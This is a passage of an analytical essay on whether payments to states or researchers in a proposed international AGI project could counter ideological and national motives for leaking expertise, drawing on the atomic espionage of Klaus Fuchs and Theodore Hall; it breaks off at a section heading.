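# Ideological and national loyalty as motives for transferring strategic expertise, and whether payments can counter them

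## Inclusion payments and the motives they are meant to outbid

Expertise transfer is the movement of strategic technical knowledge from one state or group to another. It happens when someone hands over documents, gives advice, or takes their knowledge to a new employer or country. The best-known cases involve nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union out of communist conviction. Governments now treat artificial intelligence as a strategic technology too, and the people who build it have knowledge that a rival would want.

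The problem is especially awkward for a joint project, a programme to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) that several governments sponsor and oversee together. Such a project draws staff from many countries, and some of them will have ties to states outside it. One proposed remedy is an inclusion payment, which gives a rival state, or the researchers who might help it, a benefit they would stand to lose by stealing or by building a competitor. The benefit could be salary, equity, access to the models or a share of the proceeds. Whether it works depends on why people transfer expertise, and many of those who did so in the past took little or no money for it.

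### What a rival state would get

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains a fairly detailed version of the idea. Its author calls it "work-in-progress", expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and does not plan to take the research further. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author also reports having become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The note is therefore useful only as a tentative illustration of what the terms might be.

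The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. The other founding members would share 15%. They would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Another 23% would go on sale in stages to countries that join later, including China. The remaining 10%, the inclusion payment itself, would go to every country "in good standing", with half divided equally among countries and half by population.

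A country outside the project stays in good standing if it verifiably has not trained a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations (10^27 FLOP in the draft) without the project's permission, and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggressive acts against members. In return it gets its share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models over the internet, the right to trade in AI products, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that breaks the conditions loses all of these benefits, and members exclude it from AI-related trade.

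For a large rival, the equity is probably a smaller inducement than being able to trade in AI products instead of being shut out. China, for example, has roughly a sixth of the world's people. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive about 0.8% of the equity from the half allocated by population and a few hundredths of a percent more from the half allocated per country, for a total of under 1%.

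The proposal's stated reason for all this is that states which might steal model weights, or cut corners on safety to keep up, should "actively benefit" from the arrangement and so have less reason to steal, spy or race. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. This aim is fourth in a list of five, ranked roughly by importance. The proposal also calls for very strong information security and, if the engineering allows, for splitting the encrypted weights among the founding members.

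### Paying a state and paying a person

Everything in that package goes to governments. A government that values its good standing might order its intelligence services to stop recruiting the project's staff, which could remove much of the demand for secrets. But the package does nothing directly for the researcher who decides to supply them. An inclusion payment to an individual would be something such as a better salary, personal equity or a secure right of residence. Forethought's draft treaty lets individuals buy equity as investors, but it sets out no payment meant to keep a particular researcher loyal.

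*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 Americans for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, offers some evidence of how much this gap matters. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 60% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60% of the remainder, or about a quarter of the 67, and family or friends recruited the others. The group includes people who leaked to the press, which probably raises the share of volunteers. Still, many spies act on their own initiative. A foreign government that is paid well might turn a volunteer away, but by then the volunteer has already decided to betray the project for their own reasons.

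### Spies in place and departures

Researchers can transfer knowledge while keeping their jobs or by leaving them, and pay plays a different role in each case. A spy in place keeps the job that gives access to the secrets. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years with no income other than her government salary. Kim Philby of Britain's MI6 worked unpaid for the Soviet Union for nearly three decades. Burkett observes in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* that both won repeated promotions from the people they were betraying.

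A researcher who openly resigns to work for another state or company gives up whatever the project pays her, so a raise at least enters into her comparison of the two jobs. A spy who stays in his job keeps his pay and can accept the raise while he goes on copying files.

The two routes also differ in what they transfer. Much of what a skilled researcher knows is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and which documents do not fully convey. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. The Berkeley group that invented it published many papers, yet builders elsewhere often made no progress until they brought in someone who had worked on one at Berkeley. Soviet weapons designers had Fuchs's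 documents but still had to reinvent the practical methods behind them, which took four years, slightly longer than the original project. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Its designers could read everything that the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written down, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying novel designs and materials, so missing know-how is only part of the explanation. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented. Dennis concludes more modestly that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, but doesn't stop.

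How far this applies to AI is a matter of judgement. Stolen model weights are more like a finished device than a blueprint, because the thief can run them without knowing how they were made. But a rival that wants to train the next model may well gain more from ten experienced people than from ten thousand documents. Tacit knowledge becomes less important as a field matures, though. Dennis mentions PCR, a method for copying DNA, which once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done by a machine that anyone can buy and learn to use.

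### The usual list of motives, and what it leaves out

Intelligence officers often sort spies' motives into money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego, known as MICE. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. They note that it was not based on scientific research, though it is reasonable as common sense. Money covers both greed and needs such as a relative's medical bills. Ideology means shared beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. Coercion means blackmail or threats. Levchenko used ego to mean mostly a taste for challenge and adventure, but later writers have also included wounded pride and the wish for recognition.

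National loyalty should be treated separately from ideology, because a scientist may help his country's weapons programme without holding any political doctrine. Burkett complains that the four headings leave out the pull of family, tribe, religion and nation. Herbig's category of divided loyalties does cover national loyalty, but she defines it as a commitment to another country or cause that an American puts before the United States, which groups patriots with communists. That may be good enough for a security officer, since the secrets are lost either way, but someone designing an inclusion payment needs to distinguish the two, because a payment can enrich a person's country but not a doctrine.

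Another motive is grievance, which Herbig calls disgruntlement. It is resentment or disappointment, usually over treatment at work. Charney, a psychiatrist who has interviewed several convicted spies, found that those with a grudge against their agency often still thought of themselves as patriots.

The last addition is fear of a monopoly, the belief that no single state should hold a powerful technology alone. Herbig's seven motives (money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, ingratiation, coercion, thrills and recognition) don't include it. A coder would presumably file it under divided loyalties, even if the person had no affection for the country that received the secrets. Theodore Hall, another physicist on the wartime bomb project, is the main historical example. States can feel the same fear. Forethought notes that France, Germany, Spain and Britain set up Airbus partly because they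 didn't want an American monopoly in jet airliners. Forethought also suggests that foreign researchers might grow nervous about helping to build AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can) if the United States would end up wholly dominant. Such people would be reassured by a say in who controls the technology, which a salary doesn't give them.

People mix these motives, and money in particular tends to stand in for something else. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 wanting $50,000 to clear his debts, and went on to earn an estimated $2.7 million. In later interviews he insisted that he had cared less about what the money could buy than about what it showed about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." A pay rise might have stopped him if it had come early enough and he had taken it as proof of success, but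 a loan that quietly covered his debts might not have.

### How anyone knows what moved a spy

Historians and security researchers infer a person's motive from what he received, what he did and said at the time, and what he said after capture.

Whether a spy was paid is the easiest sign of motive to check, but it is easy to misread, because going unpaid is evidence of conviction only if the spy passed up a chance to be paid. Of the 94 people in Herbig's data who received nothing, the authorities intercepted 46 before they could hand over any information and collect payment. Only 24, about a quarter of the 94, acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment.

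Conduct and words from the time of the crime are better evidence of motive. In one of Herbig's cases, a hidden FBI camera filmed a businessman working for a Chinese intelligence contact as he put a bundle of folded bills into the shirt pocket of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. On the tape, Bergersen worries that he'll go to jail if anyone finds out. In court he denied that money had been his motive and blamed his drinking and gambling. Herbig still ranks money first, ahead of friendship and the hope of a better job, and the tape makes that hard to dispute.

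Statements made after capture are the weakest evidence. Herbig warns that captured spies come to view their past intentions generously, and they often want to impress a judge. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who let an Israeli official photograph classified US Army documents between 1979 and 1985, told the court, "I thought I was helping the state of Israel without harming the United States." He took no money while he was spying, which supports his account, but Herbig also mentions hints that someone quietly looked after him in retirement and during the prosecution. The clinical literature has a similar weakness, because researchers meet only spies who have been caught. Charney concluded that an intolerable sense of personal failure drives insiders to spy, but he based this on three men in custody while serving on their defence teams.

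Later testimony still has some value. Herbig concedes that for some offenders it is the only surviving evidence, and she calls her own ranking of each person's motives a subjective judgement. But where later testimony conflicts with the record from the time, the record should take precedence.

### Three things "money cannot buy off" might mean

People who say that money cannot buy off a committed scientist could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different policy.

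They may mean that no sum a project could budget would be enough, even if the person might accept a larger one. Evidence for this would be a large offer that the person turned down, or a comfortable income that he knowingly put at risk. If this is right, the project should spend its money on security and be careful about who gets access.

They may mean that money is the wrong benefit and another would work. A researcher who is indifferent to a bonus might care a great deal about a visa, public credit for her work, or a vote for her country on the project's board. Burkett recommends small favours, such as help with a visa, to create a sense of obligation in a potential agent. But he is writing about how to get people to spy, which is the opposite of the joint project's task, and he draws on tradecraft and general psychology rather than on any trial with scientists. Unpaid spying is equally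 consistent with this claim and with the claim that no sum is enough. Montes told her sentencing court that she felt morally obliged to help Cuba defend itself against American policy. She said this after her capture, but if it is true, no personal benefit would have kept her from spying, while a change in the policy might have.

Another possibility is that the offer itself makes matters worse, as recruiters have long suspected. The training material of the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, ended its advice on recruiting agents with a warning in capitals against trying to buy people. Burkett adds that a committed agent may feel like hired help if his case officer treats him as someone working for money. He also quotes a post-war officer who had watched colleagues cut off funds to enforce discipline and get unreliable information as a result. These are practitioners' beliefs,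 and by Burkett's own account the OSS warning lost much of its force in the Cold War, when money became the motive officers thought of first. Psychologists have since tested the idea with actual offers, and their results are a better guide.

The saying may also be wrong about a given person. Money is still the most common motive in Herbig's data, and the United States has paid former Soviet weapons scientists in the belief that pay would keep them from selling their skills. Each case, from Fuchs onwards, therefore requires asking whether anyone offered the person money or would have if asked, whether he wanted something else that either side could have given him, and whether any offer weakened his resolve, strengthened it or had no effect.

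## Klaus Fuchs: espionage from communist conviction

Klaus Fuchs was born near Frankfurt in 1911. His father, Emil, a Lutheran pastor and socialist who later became a Quaker, taught his children to put conscience before authority. Fuchs studied in Leipzig and then Kiel as the Weimar Republic was failing, and at first he supported the Social Democrats. He broke with them in 1932, when they backed Marshal Hindenburg for president. According to a review of Robert Williams's biography in The New York Review of Books, he had thought the Communists dogmatic but joined them because they seemed to him the only party still committed to fighting the Nazis. Nazi thugs once beat him up for joining and threw him into a river.

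Fuchs went into hiding after the Reichstag fire of February 1933. The Communist Party helped him get to Paris that summer, and by September he was in England, where he was treated well for most of the next seven years. He took a doctorate at Bristol with help from academic grants, then moved to Edinburgh to work with Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics.

In the spring of 1940 Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy alien and sent him to a camp in Canada. In the US Congress's main study of the case, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the writer Kurt Singer argues that internment revived his dormant communist faith. But Max Perutz, a biologist interned in the same camp, quotes Born in the *London Review of Books* as remembering that Fuchs was already "passionately pro-Russian" during the Soviet war with Finland, which ended before his internment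 began.

Fuchs was free again in January 1941. That summer the physicist Rudolf Peierls hired him at Birmingham to do theoretical work for Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project. The authorities knew of a Gestapo report that named him as a communist, but they couldn't confirm it, and the Gestapo often applied that label. He became a British subject in 1942.

### When he began

Fuchs volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union without being recruited. "When I learned about the purpose of the work I decided to inform Russia," he said in his confession. He went to Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist, and was soon in touch with Soviet military intelligence. The sources disagree about the year he volunteered. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* gives 1941. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the British security service's own account, gives late 1941, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. The National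 Archives' catalogue of the MI5 files gives 1942. Fuchs himself also said 1942, but he gave the beginning of the year at one point and the middle at another. The University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs* gives 1943.

The last date is almost certainly wrong, since Fuchs had no reason to confess to an extra year of spying. Most likely, the approach came in late 1941 and regular meetings began in 1942. That sequence fits his claim that he acted once he knew what the work was for, and it means he was already a Soviet source when he swore allegiance to the king. MI5 also keeps to the earlier date, even though it knows he confessed only to the later one.

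### The British mission as his way in

In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to combine their countries' atomic work. Britain had been designing a plant for gaseous diffusion, a process that concentrates the explosive form of uranium by repeatedly pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. It gave up the plant that year and sent the leading designers to help the Americans with theirs. Fuchs arrived in New York with them in December.

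He therefore entered the Manhattan Project as the representative of an ally. The FBI later found in the files that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had relied on a British assurance that every member of the mission had clearance. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explains that American officers didn't ask what evidence supported the assurance because Britain was a sovereign nation. Little evidence supported it in Fuchs's case. *The Spy Who Changed the World*, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's account of Mike Rossiter's biography, reports that MI5 had one day to review him and that some of its specialists in communist infiltration were suspicious.

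As a member of the mission, Fuchs probably saw more than an American in a similar job would have. The Manhattan Project kept people in one part of the work from learning about the others, but Britain did not. Karl Cohen, who directed theoretical work on diffusion at Columbia University, believed that by the end of 1943 Fuchs had as full a picture as the Americans with the most responsibility. In New York he calculated how fluctuations in the flow of gas would affect the plant's output, for which he needed to know the number and size of its stages, the temperatures and pressures, and the intended quantity and purity of its uranium. Manson Benedict, a senior engineer at the company designing the plant, wrote that the British group's investigations there were helpful but that none was vital to the plant's success.

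The balance was different at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, where Fuchs moved in August 1944. Hans Bethe, who headed his division, called him one of its most valuable men. Almost all the American scientists believed that the bomb would have come materially later without their British and Canadian colleagues. Leaving the British out would have kept Fuchs away from Los Alamos, but the project would have lost valuable help, and he could still have passed on British work, as he had been doing for about two years. Better vetting would have been a less damaging remedy. A joint AI project would face the same problem whenever a member government vouched for its own people. If the other members politely accepted that assurance without checking it, the project would be as exposed as Groves was.

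The partnership suffered when the case became public. Perutz says that American distrust of British security destroyed all prospect of joint atomic work, and quotes Dean Acheson, then Secretary of State, on the "deep freeze" that followed. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, agrees that talks between Britain, the United States and Canada stopped when Fuchs was arrested, but says that the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, already strained by American reluctance to share, did not change.

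### What he passed on, and how much time it saved

Fuchs first told Soviet intelligence that a bomb was possible in principle and that Britain was taking the first steps towards one. He gave the critical mass of a uranium bomb (the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction) and his own theoretical work on separating uranium. In the United States he met a courier, Harry Gold, and passed on details of the diffusion process. He once handed over 13 papers and a report of 35 to 40 pages.

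The most damaging material came from Los Alamos. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that a plutonium bomb has to be set off by implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal very quickly from all sides. Fuchs told the Soviet Union about the fission rate, the principle of implosion, the arrangement of explosive "lenses" that shapes the blast, the dimensions of the explosive and roughly how much plutonium was needed. He drove out of the compound with a pile of secret documents in his car, including a scale drawing of the bomb. After the war he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment, and always voted for secrecy at meetings on what to declassify. He also told his contacts that Britain was building its own bomb before the Cabinet knew.

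Most estimates of the time this saved fall between one and two years. Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, both suggested about a year for Fuchs alone. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said one to two years for Fuchs and his associates. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated 18 months or more for four suspected or convicted spies together. Russian physicists told Peierls that Fuchs had saved them one to two years, and a former head of East Germany's nuclear research institute said two. William Laurence, science writer of the *New York Times*, was convinced that the saving was at least three years and possibly ten.

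The American figures were guesses by people who knew how long their own work had taken but very little about the Soviet programme. The Russian physicists were better placed to judge, but their estimate is second-hand, and they had some reason to play down a spy's contribution. Perutz distrusts all such numbers because research doesn't advance at a steady rate. German physicists never achieved a chain reaction during the war because they had measured one quantity wrongly, and Soviet physicists might have lost years to a similar mistake.

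There are also reasons to think the saving was smaller. Time's *Problem in Security* reported doubts at the time that such abstract knowledge could be passed on in usable form, since one good physicist has trouble explaining it to another even face to face. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected in 1941 that reports of Western atomic research were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Soviet scientists working under him presumably had to check much of what they received. One to two years is a reasonable working figure for the saving, but only a rough estimate.

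### His own account of why

By 1949 American codebreakers had deciphered wartime Soviet cables that pointed to Fuchs. The cables were too secret to use in court, so MI5 needed a confession. Its interrogator, William Skardon, accused Fuchs of spying in December. Fuchs denied it until 24 January 1950, when he confessed over an afternoon. Three days later he dictated and signed a statement. On 1 March a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum.

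In his statement, Fuchs describes a commitment that grew in steps. In the extract reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says he at first meant only to tell the Russian authorities that work on a bomb was going on. They asked for more, and he agreed. He mainly passed on the results of his own work until Los Alamos, where he gave away the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he calls the worst thing he did. In another passage, read out in court, he says he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death.

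Fuchs regarded spying as a duty that overrode his oath. Skardon testified that Fuchs took the oath of allegiance seriously but claimed that if Britain came to resemble the Germany of 1932, he had the right to follow his conscience out of loyalty to humanity in general. Dick White, who later headed MI5, thought Fuchs's motives "relatively speaking pure" and described him as a scientist angry that Britain and America were withholding vital information from an ally. Britain did try to keep advanced radar from the Soviet Union while sharing it with the United States, though it sent the Soviets aircraft, ammunition and three million pairs of boots.

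In the best-known passage, Fuchs said that he had used his Marxist philosophy to set up two compartments in his mind. In one he could make friends, help people and be the man he wanted to be. The other held the spying, and he trusted it to step in whenever he came close to giving himself away. "I could forget the other compartment and still rely on it," he said. At the time he thought this had made him a free man, because he had become independent of the society around him. Looking back, he called it "a controlled schizophrenia", meaning a deliberate split in his life, not the illness.

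Fuchs gradually lost faith in Soviet policy. The Soviet pact with Hitler in 1939 had troubled him, but he decided that Stalin was buying time. After the war he came to disapprove of much of what the Soviet government and the Communist Party did. He still believed that they would build a new world, and that one day he would take part in it and tell them where they had gone wrong. At Harwell he began to select what he passed on, a process that "went up and down with my inner struggles". He missed one meeting because he was ill, then decided not to go to the next. His last handover was in February or March 1949, almost a year before he confessed.

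### How far to believe him

Fuchs gave this account before his arrest, but he was hardly speaking freely. He knew MI5 had evidence against him, and he seems to have thought that if he cooperated he could go on working at Harwell. MI5 calls the confession "somewhat partial" and says he consistently refused to discuss some aspects of his spying. He told Skardon that the people who linked him to the Russians had trusted him with their lives, and that he might never be able to give them away.

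Contemporaries who read the statement were struck by its vanity. The writer Rebecca West, who reported on several treason trials, noted that a man of 38 accused of an appalling crime began by assuring the officers that he'd had a happy childhood. She thought the controlled schizophrenia was "plain lying and cheating". Perutz saw arrogance bordering on megalomania. In prison Fuchs told Peierls that he would first help the Soviet Union win control everywhere and then point out the system's faults to its rulers, but he never did point them out. After his release in 1959 he settled in East Germany, where he became an honoured citizen. Years later he told a visiting colleague that Andrei Sakharov, the dissident Soviet physicist, was a traitor who deserved worse than exile.

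This casts some doubt on Fuchs's claim that he had already lost faith and was passing less, since a man who expects to be judged has good reason to say so. Michael Perrin, the British atomic official who took down the technical details, was impressed by how much Fuchs had kept from the Russians after the war, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls him a "conscientious spy" on that basis. But the evidence for what he withheld came mainly from Fuchs himself. Perrin also testified that the information Fuchs passed in 1947 was of the greatest possible value to an enemy, so Fuchs can't have been very selective at first.

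The evidence for Fuchs's main motive doesn't depend on his confession, though. He joined the Communists when it could only get him hurt, defended the Soviet Union in front of sceptical colleagues in Edinburgh, offered his secrets without being asked, and went to live in a communist state once he was free to leave Britain. Nearly all of this conduct is consistent with communist conviction. The committee's staff suggested that he may also have enjoyed the secret importance, which is plausible but rests on little more than the observation that he was shy. The story of the two compartments, and of the friendships that broke them down, relies much more on his word.

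### The hundred pounds

Fuchs accepted small sums for expenses in his early years as a spy, and one larger payment of £100 soon after he returned to England in 1946. Time reported in 1959 that "a mere $280 was all he got", while the congressional study gives about $400. Both figures probably refer to the same £100, which was worth about $400 when he took it and $280 after the pound was devalued in September 1949.

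Fuchs's explanation for taking the £100 is odd enough to be believable. A friend had told him that he thought Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had taken money from the Russians, had accepted it only as a token. After thinking this over, Fuchs took the £100 as a symbolic payment to show his subservience to the cause. The sum was about three weeks of his 1949 salary.

Soviet intelligence seems to have viewed the money similarly. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy describes giving agents token cash as a standard technique for compromising them, which marked their submission and made them easier to blackmail later. A Soviet report quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* calls him a "devout Communist" whose only financial reward was occasional gifts. That is better evidence than anything he told Skardon, because Soviet intelligence, unlike Fuchs, had no reason to try to impress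 a British judge. Fuchs also had about seven years to ask for more money, whereas the authorities caught many of the unpaid people in Herbig's data before they could collect.

Fuchs took the payment at about the time his doubts were beginning, and Singer thinks he did so to show that he didn't want a way back. If so, the money strengthened his commitment when his belief was wavering, though that is a guess about his state of mind.

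### Whether higher pay would have stopped him

A bigger salary almost certainly would not have stopped Fuchs from spying. Britain paid him throughout his time in the United States and later at Harwell, so he stood to lose pay only if he was caught. A bigger salary would have given him more to lose, but he had believed since his days in the German underground that he was risking his life. He also kept spying while his career prospered. He ran a division at Harwell, and in 1950 he was still confident that he could easily get a university post if he had to leave.

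About three months before Fuchs's arrest, Harwell promoted him and raised his salary by an eighth, from $4,480 to $5,040 a year, to keep him from noticing that he was under investigation. He had made his last handover the previous spring, so the promotion can't show how a rise would have affected an active spy.

Nobody ever offered Fuchs a large sum to stay loyal, so his case does not test whether payment would have worked. But he did want something from the West, and he wanted it for the Soviet Union. Of the three meanings of "money cannot buy off" a scientist, his case therefore fits the claim that money was the wrong benefit at least as well as the claim that no sum would have been enough.

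### Whether official sharing would have stopped him

On White's reading, Fuchs objected that Britain and the United States were not telling an ally about the bomb. Some other scientists felt the same. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to share atomic secrets with the Soviet Union to prevent an arms race, but they refused. If the two governments had told Stalin about the bomb in 1941 or 1942, they would have done openly what Fuchs says he first set out to do, and he might not have felt obliged to act himself.

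This is easy to overstate, because Fuchs went past his own limits whenever the Russians asked him to. He meant to report only that the project existed, but within a few years he was handing over a drawing of the plutonium bomb. An official announcement that left out the designs would still have left Moscow wanting them, and Fuchs could have supplied them. He also kept spying for more than three years after Germany's defeat, when the Soviet Union was no longer an ally fighting for survival, and by then he was betraying British plans as well as wartime research. His belief that Russia would build a new world gave him a reason to help it in peacetime too.

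Soviet suspicion would have been another obstacle. If Beria could suspect that secret reports were a trap, he would hardly have trusted a file from the British government, and a spy who could confirm that the file was complete would still have been useful. Only full sharing would have made Fuchs redundant, and a treaty providing for that would have given the Soviet Union most of what it got from his spying. Partial sharing might have kept him from making the first approach, but there is much less reason to think that it would have stopped him once he had begun.

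### What friendship did

Fuchs had friends throughout his career as a spy. In Birmingham he lived with the Peierls family and was a favourite of the children. At Los Alamos he visited colleagues at home about twice a week and lent his car to Richard Feynman to visit his wife, who was in hospital with tuberculosis. Bethe remembered being on very friendly terms with him, though he told the FBI that Fuchs stayed aloof from political discussions and seemed to live for his work. These friendships did not stop Fuchs from spying, and if he described his two mental compartments truthfully, he kept them so that friendship would not interfere.

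By his own account, Harwell was different because of the friends he made there. Most of the English people he had known before the war were left-wing and shared something of his outlook. At Harwell he met all kinds, and saw in many of them a "deep rooted firmness" that let them lead decent lives. He didn't know where it came from and didn't think they did either. He grew close to Henry Arnold, the establishment's security officer, as well as Herbert Skinner, a senior colleague, and Skinner's wife Erna, with whom he was having an affair. When Skardon questioned him, he was terribly worried about how his behaviour would affect these friendships, especially the one with Arnold.

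These ties seem to have done more to bring about the confession than to end the spying. In his statement, Fuchs attributes his decision to stop to doubts about Soviet policy. Friendship becomes prominent later, when he realises that leaving Harwell under suspicion would damage it and cast suspicion on his friends. In Rossiter's account, Erna Skinner helped persuade him just before he confessed. His father, Emil, also mattered, because he was about to take a chair at Leipzig, in communist East Germany. Fuchs reported this to the authorities himself, which gave Skardon his pretext for the interviews. Fuchs later said he had lacked the courage to settle matters on his own and had taken them out of his own hands.

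Even so, he talked only after MI5 had told him what it knew, and he told Skardon shortly before giving in that he would never be persuaded. Without the deciphered cables, he might have kept his friends, his post and his secret simply by staying away from the meetings. Personal ties may restrain a spy whose beliefs are already weakening, and they can make him want to confess. With Fuchs they took years to have any effect, and he had given away the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, before he met most of the people at Harwell whose opinion of him he came to value.

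## Theodore Hall: espionage from fear of an American monopoly

Theodore Hall and Fuchs told the Soviet Union how to detonate a plutonium bomb within months of each other, and neither man knew about the other. Hall, the son of a New York furrier, arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944, aged 18. His left-wing sympathies were obvious, according to Kirkus Reviews, but he had no trouble with the security check. He later said he spied because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb.

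The fullest account of Hall is *Bombshell* (1997), by the reporters Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who interviewed him for hours and obtained two written statements. Evidence from the time comes from Venona, the American codebreaking programme that had exposed Fuchs, and from a report by the first Soviet agent he met.

### A birthday trip to New York

By the summer of 1944 the German army was retreating, and Hall began to worry that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. He shared his concerns with Saville Sax, his former Harvard roommate. In October he took leave for his 19th birthday, and the two searched New York for someone in Soviet intelligence.

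Hall found Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who worked for Soviet intelligence. Sax took a copy of Hall's report to the Soviet consulate to speed things up. Hall was due back at Los Alamos, so the consulate officer had to decide quickly. He let Kurnakov sound Hall out and arrange further contact. The cable that reported this to Moscow on 12 November is in the CIA's *Selected Venona Messages*. It gives Hall's full name, which later made him easy to identify. It also records that he acted on Sax's advice and left a photograph of himself.

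### What he passed on

At that first meeting Hall gave Kurnakov a list of the project's scientists and a written report on progress at Los Alamos, explained the principles of the bomb, and offered to arrange more meetings. Later that year he met Sax in New Mexico and gave him a note describing implosion, which Sax carried to New York. Albright and Kunstel believe that the Soviet Union first learned of implosion from this note, before Fuchs or David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, reported it. In March 1945 Moscow sent New York an evaluation that said Hall's material was of "great interest". Lona Cohen, a young Communist Party activist, replaced Sax as courier that year.

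How much Hall's espionage helped the Soviet bomb project is disputed. Albright and Kunstel think that Hall and Fuchs together brought the Soviet bomb forward by two to five years, while most estimates for Fuchs alone are one to two years. Cathcart (1996), in *Secret messages that unmasked Stalin's spies*, calls Hall's role "minor at best", arguing that such a junior scientist couldn't have known a fraction of what Fuchs knew. That may be too dismissive, since Hall worked on implosion himself. Weinstein (1997), a historian of Soviet espionage who reviewed *Bombshell*, thinks the comparison with Fuchs can't be settled until Russia releases more of its files. Hall's main contribution may have been to corroborate Fuchs's reports. Beria suspected a trap, and two sources who agreed without knowing each other would have been harder to dismiss than one.

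### Why nobody prosecuted him

American codebreakers had identified Hall by early 1950. The FBI questioned him and Sax separately for three hours in Chicago in March 1951, and Hall denied everything. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the government's only evidence was the cables, which it was unwilling to reveal in court, as it had been in Fuchs's case. A senior FBI official also doubted that a court would admit them, because they were hearsay.

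The journalist Dave Lindorff offers another explanation in The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. Hall's older brother Edward was an Air Force officer who designed engines for nuclear missiles. Lindorff obtained Edward's FBI file, which shows that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote to the Air Force about the brothers in January 1951. FBI agents interviewed Edward that June, and the Air Force promoted him soon afterwards. The FBI ended its close surveillance of Theodore the following February. Lindorff infers that the Air Force was protecting its missile expert. Peter Kuznick, a historian he interviewed, adds that prosecutors could have charged Hall's wife to put pressure on him, as they did with Julius Rosenberg, who had recruited Greenglass. The Soviet Union had also already learned of the codebreaking from one of its spies.

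The timing suggests that the Air Force may have intervened, but Lindorff cites no document in which it asked the FBI to stop investigating Hall. The comparison with Rosenberg is also weaker than it looks, because prosecutors had Greenglass as a witness against Rosenberg, while nobody was willing to testify against Hall. The lack of evidence is probably enough to explain why Hall stayed free, though his brother's importance may have made officials less keen to keep investigating.

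Hall left atomic physics for biophysics and moved to Cambridge in 1962. The first public release of Venona translations came in July 1995, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Venona Story*. Albright and Kunstel accept that Hall would never have acknowledged his contact with the Soviet Union without the Venona cables.

### The argument from monopoly

In written statements quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, Hall said he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. In a 1998 CNN television interview, he said that a monopoly could turn one nation into a menace like Nazi Germany.

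His reasoning seems to have gone like this:

1. A state that alone has atomic bombs can threaten or attack others without fear of retaliation.
2. The United States would soon be that state, and a depression might bring a fascist government to power there.
3. If another state had the bomb too, each would be afraid to use it.
4. Hall was able to help the Soviet Union become that other state, so he ought to.

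The argument doesn't explain why the Soviet Union was a suitable choice. Hall gave a reason in 1944, when Kurnakov, who was wary of an FBI trap, asked him why he thought it necessary to reveal American secrets for the Soviet Union's sake. According to Kurnakov's report, which Weinstein found in the KGB's records, Hall replied that "no country except for the Soviet Union" could be entrusted with "such a terrible thing". This fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because anyone who really believed it should have wanted a Soviet monopoly rather than a balance between two powers.

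Kurnakov's record of the conversation does not clearly outweigh Hall's statement 53 years later, even though it dates from the time. Hall needed to convince a suspicious stranger, and Kurnakov had his own reasons to send Moscow an answer it would like. Hall's account also conflicts with what he did. He wrote that he had contemplated "a very limited contact", just to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, yet he handed over a technical report at the first meeting and offered to supply more. Most likely he did fear an American monopoly, and his faith in the Soviet Union kept him from worrying much about helping it end that monopoly. That makes him a less clear example of the monopoly motive than his later statements suggest.

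### What he could have known

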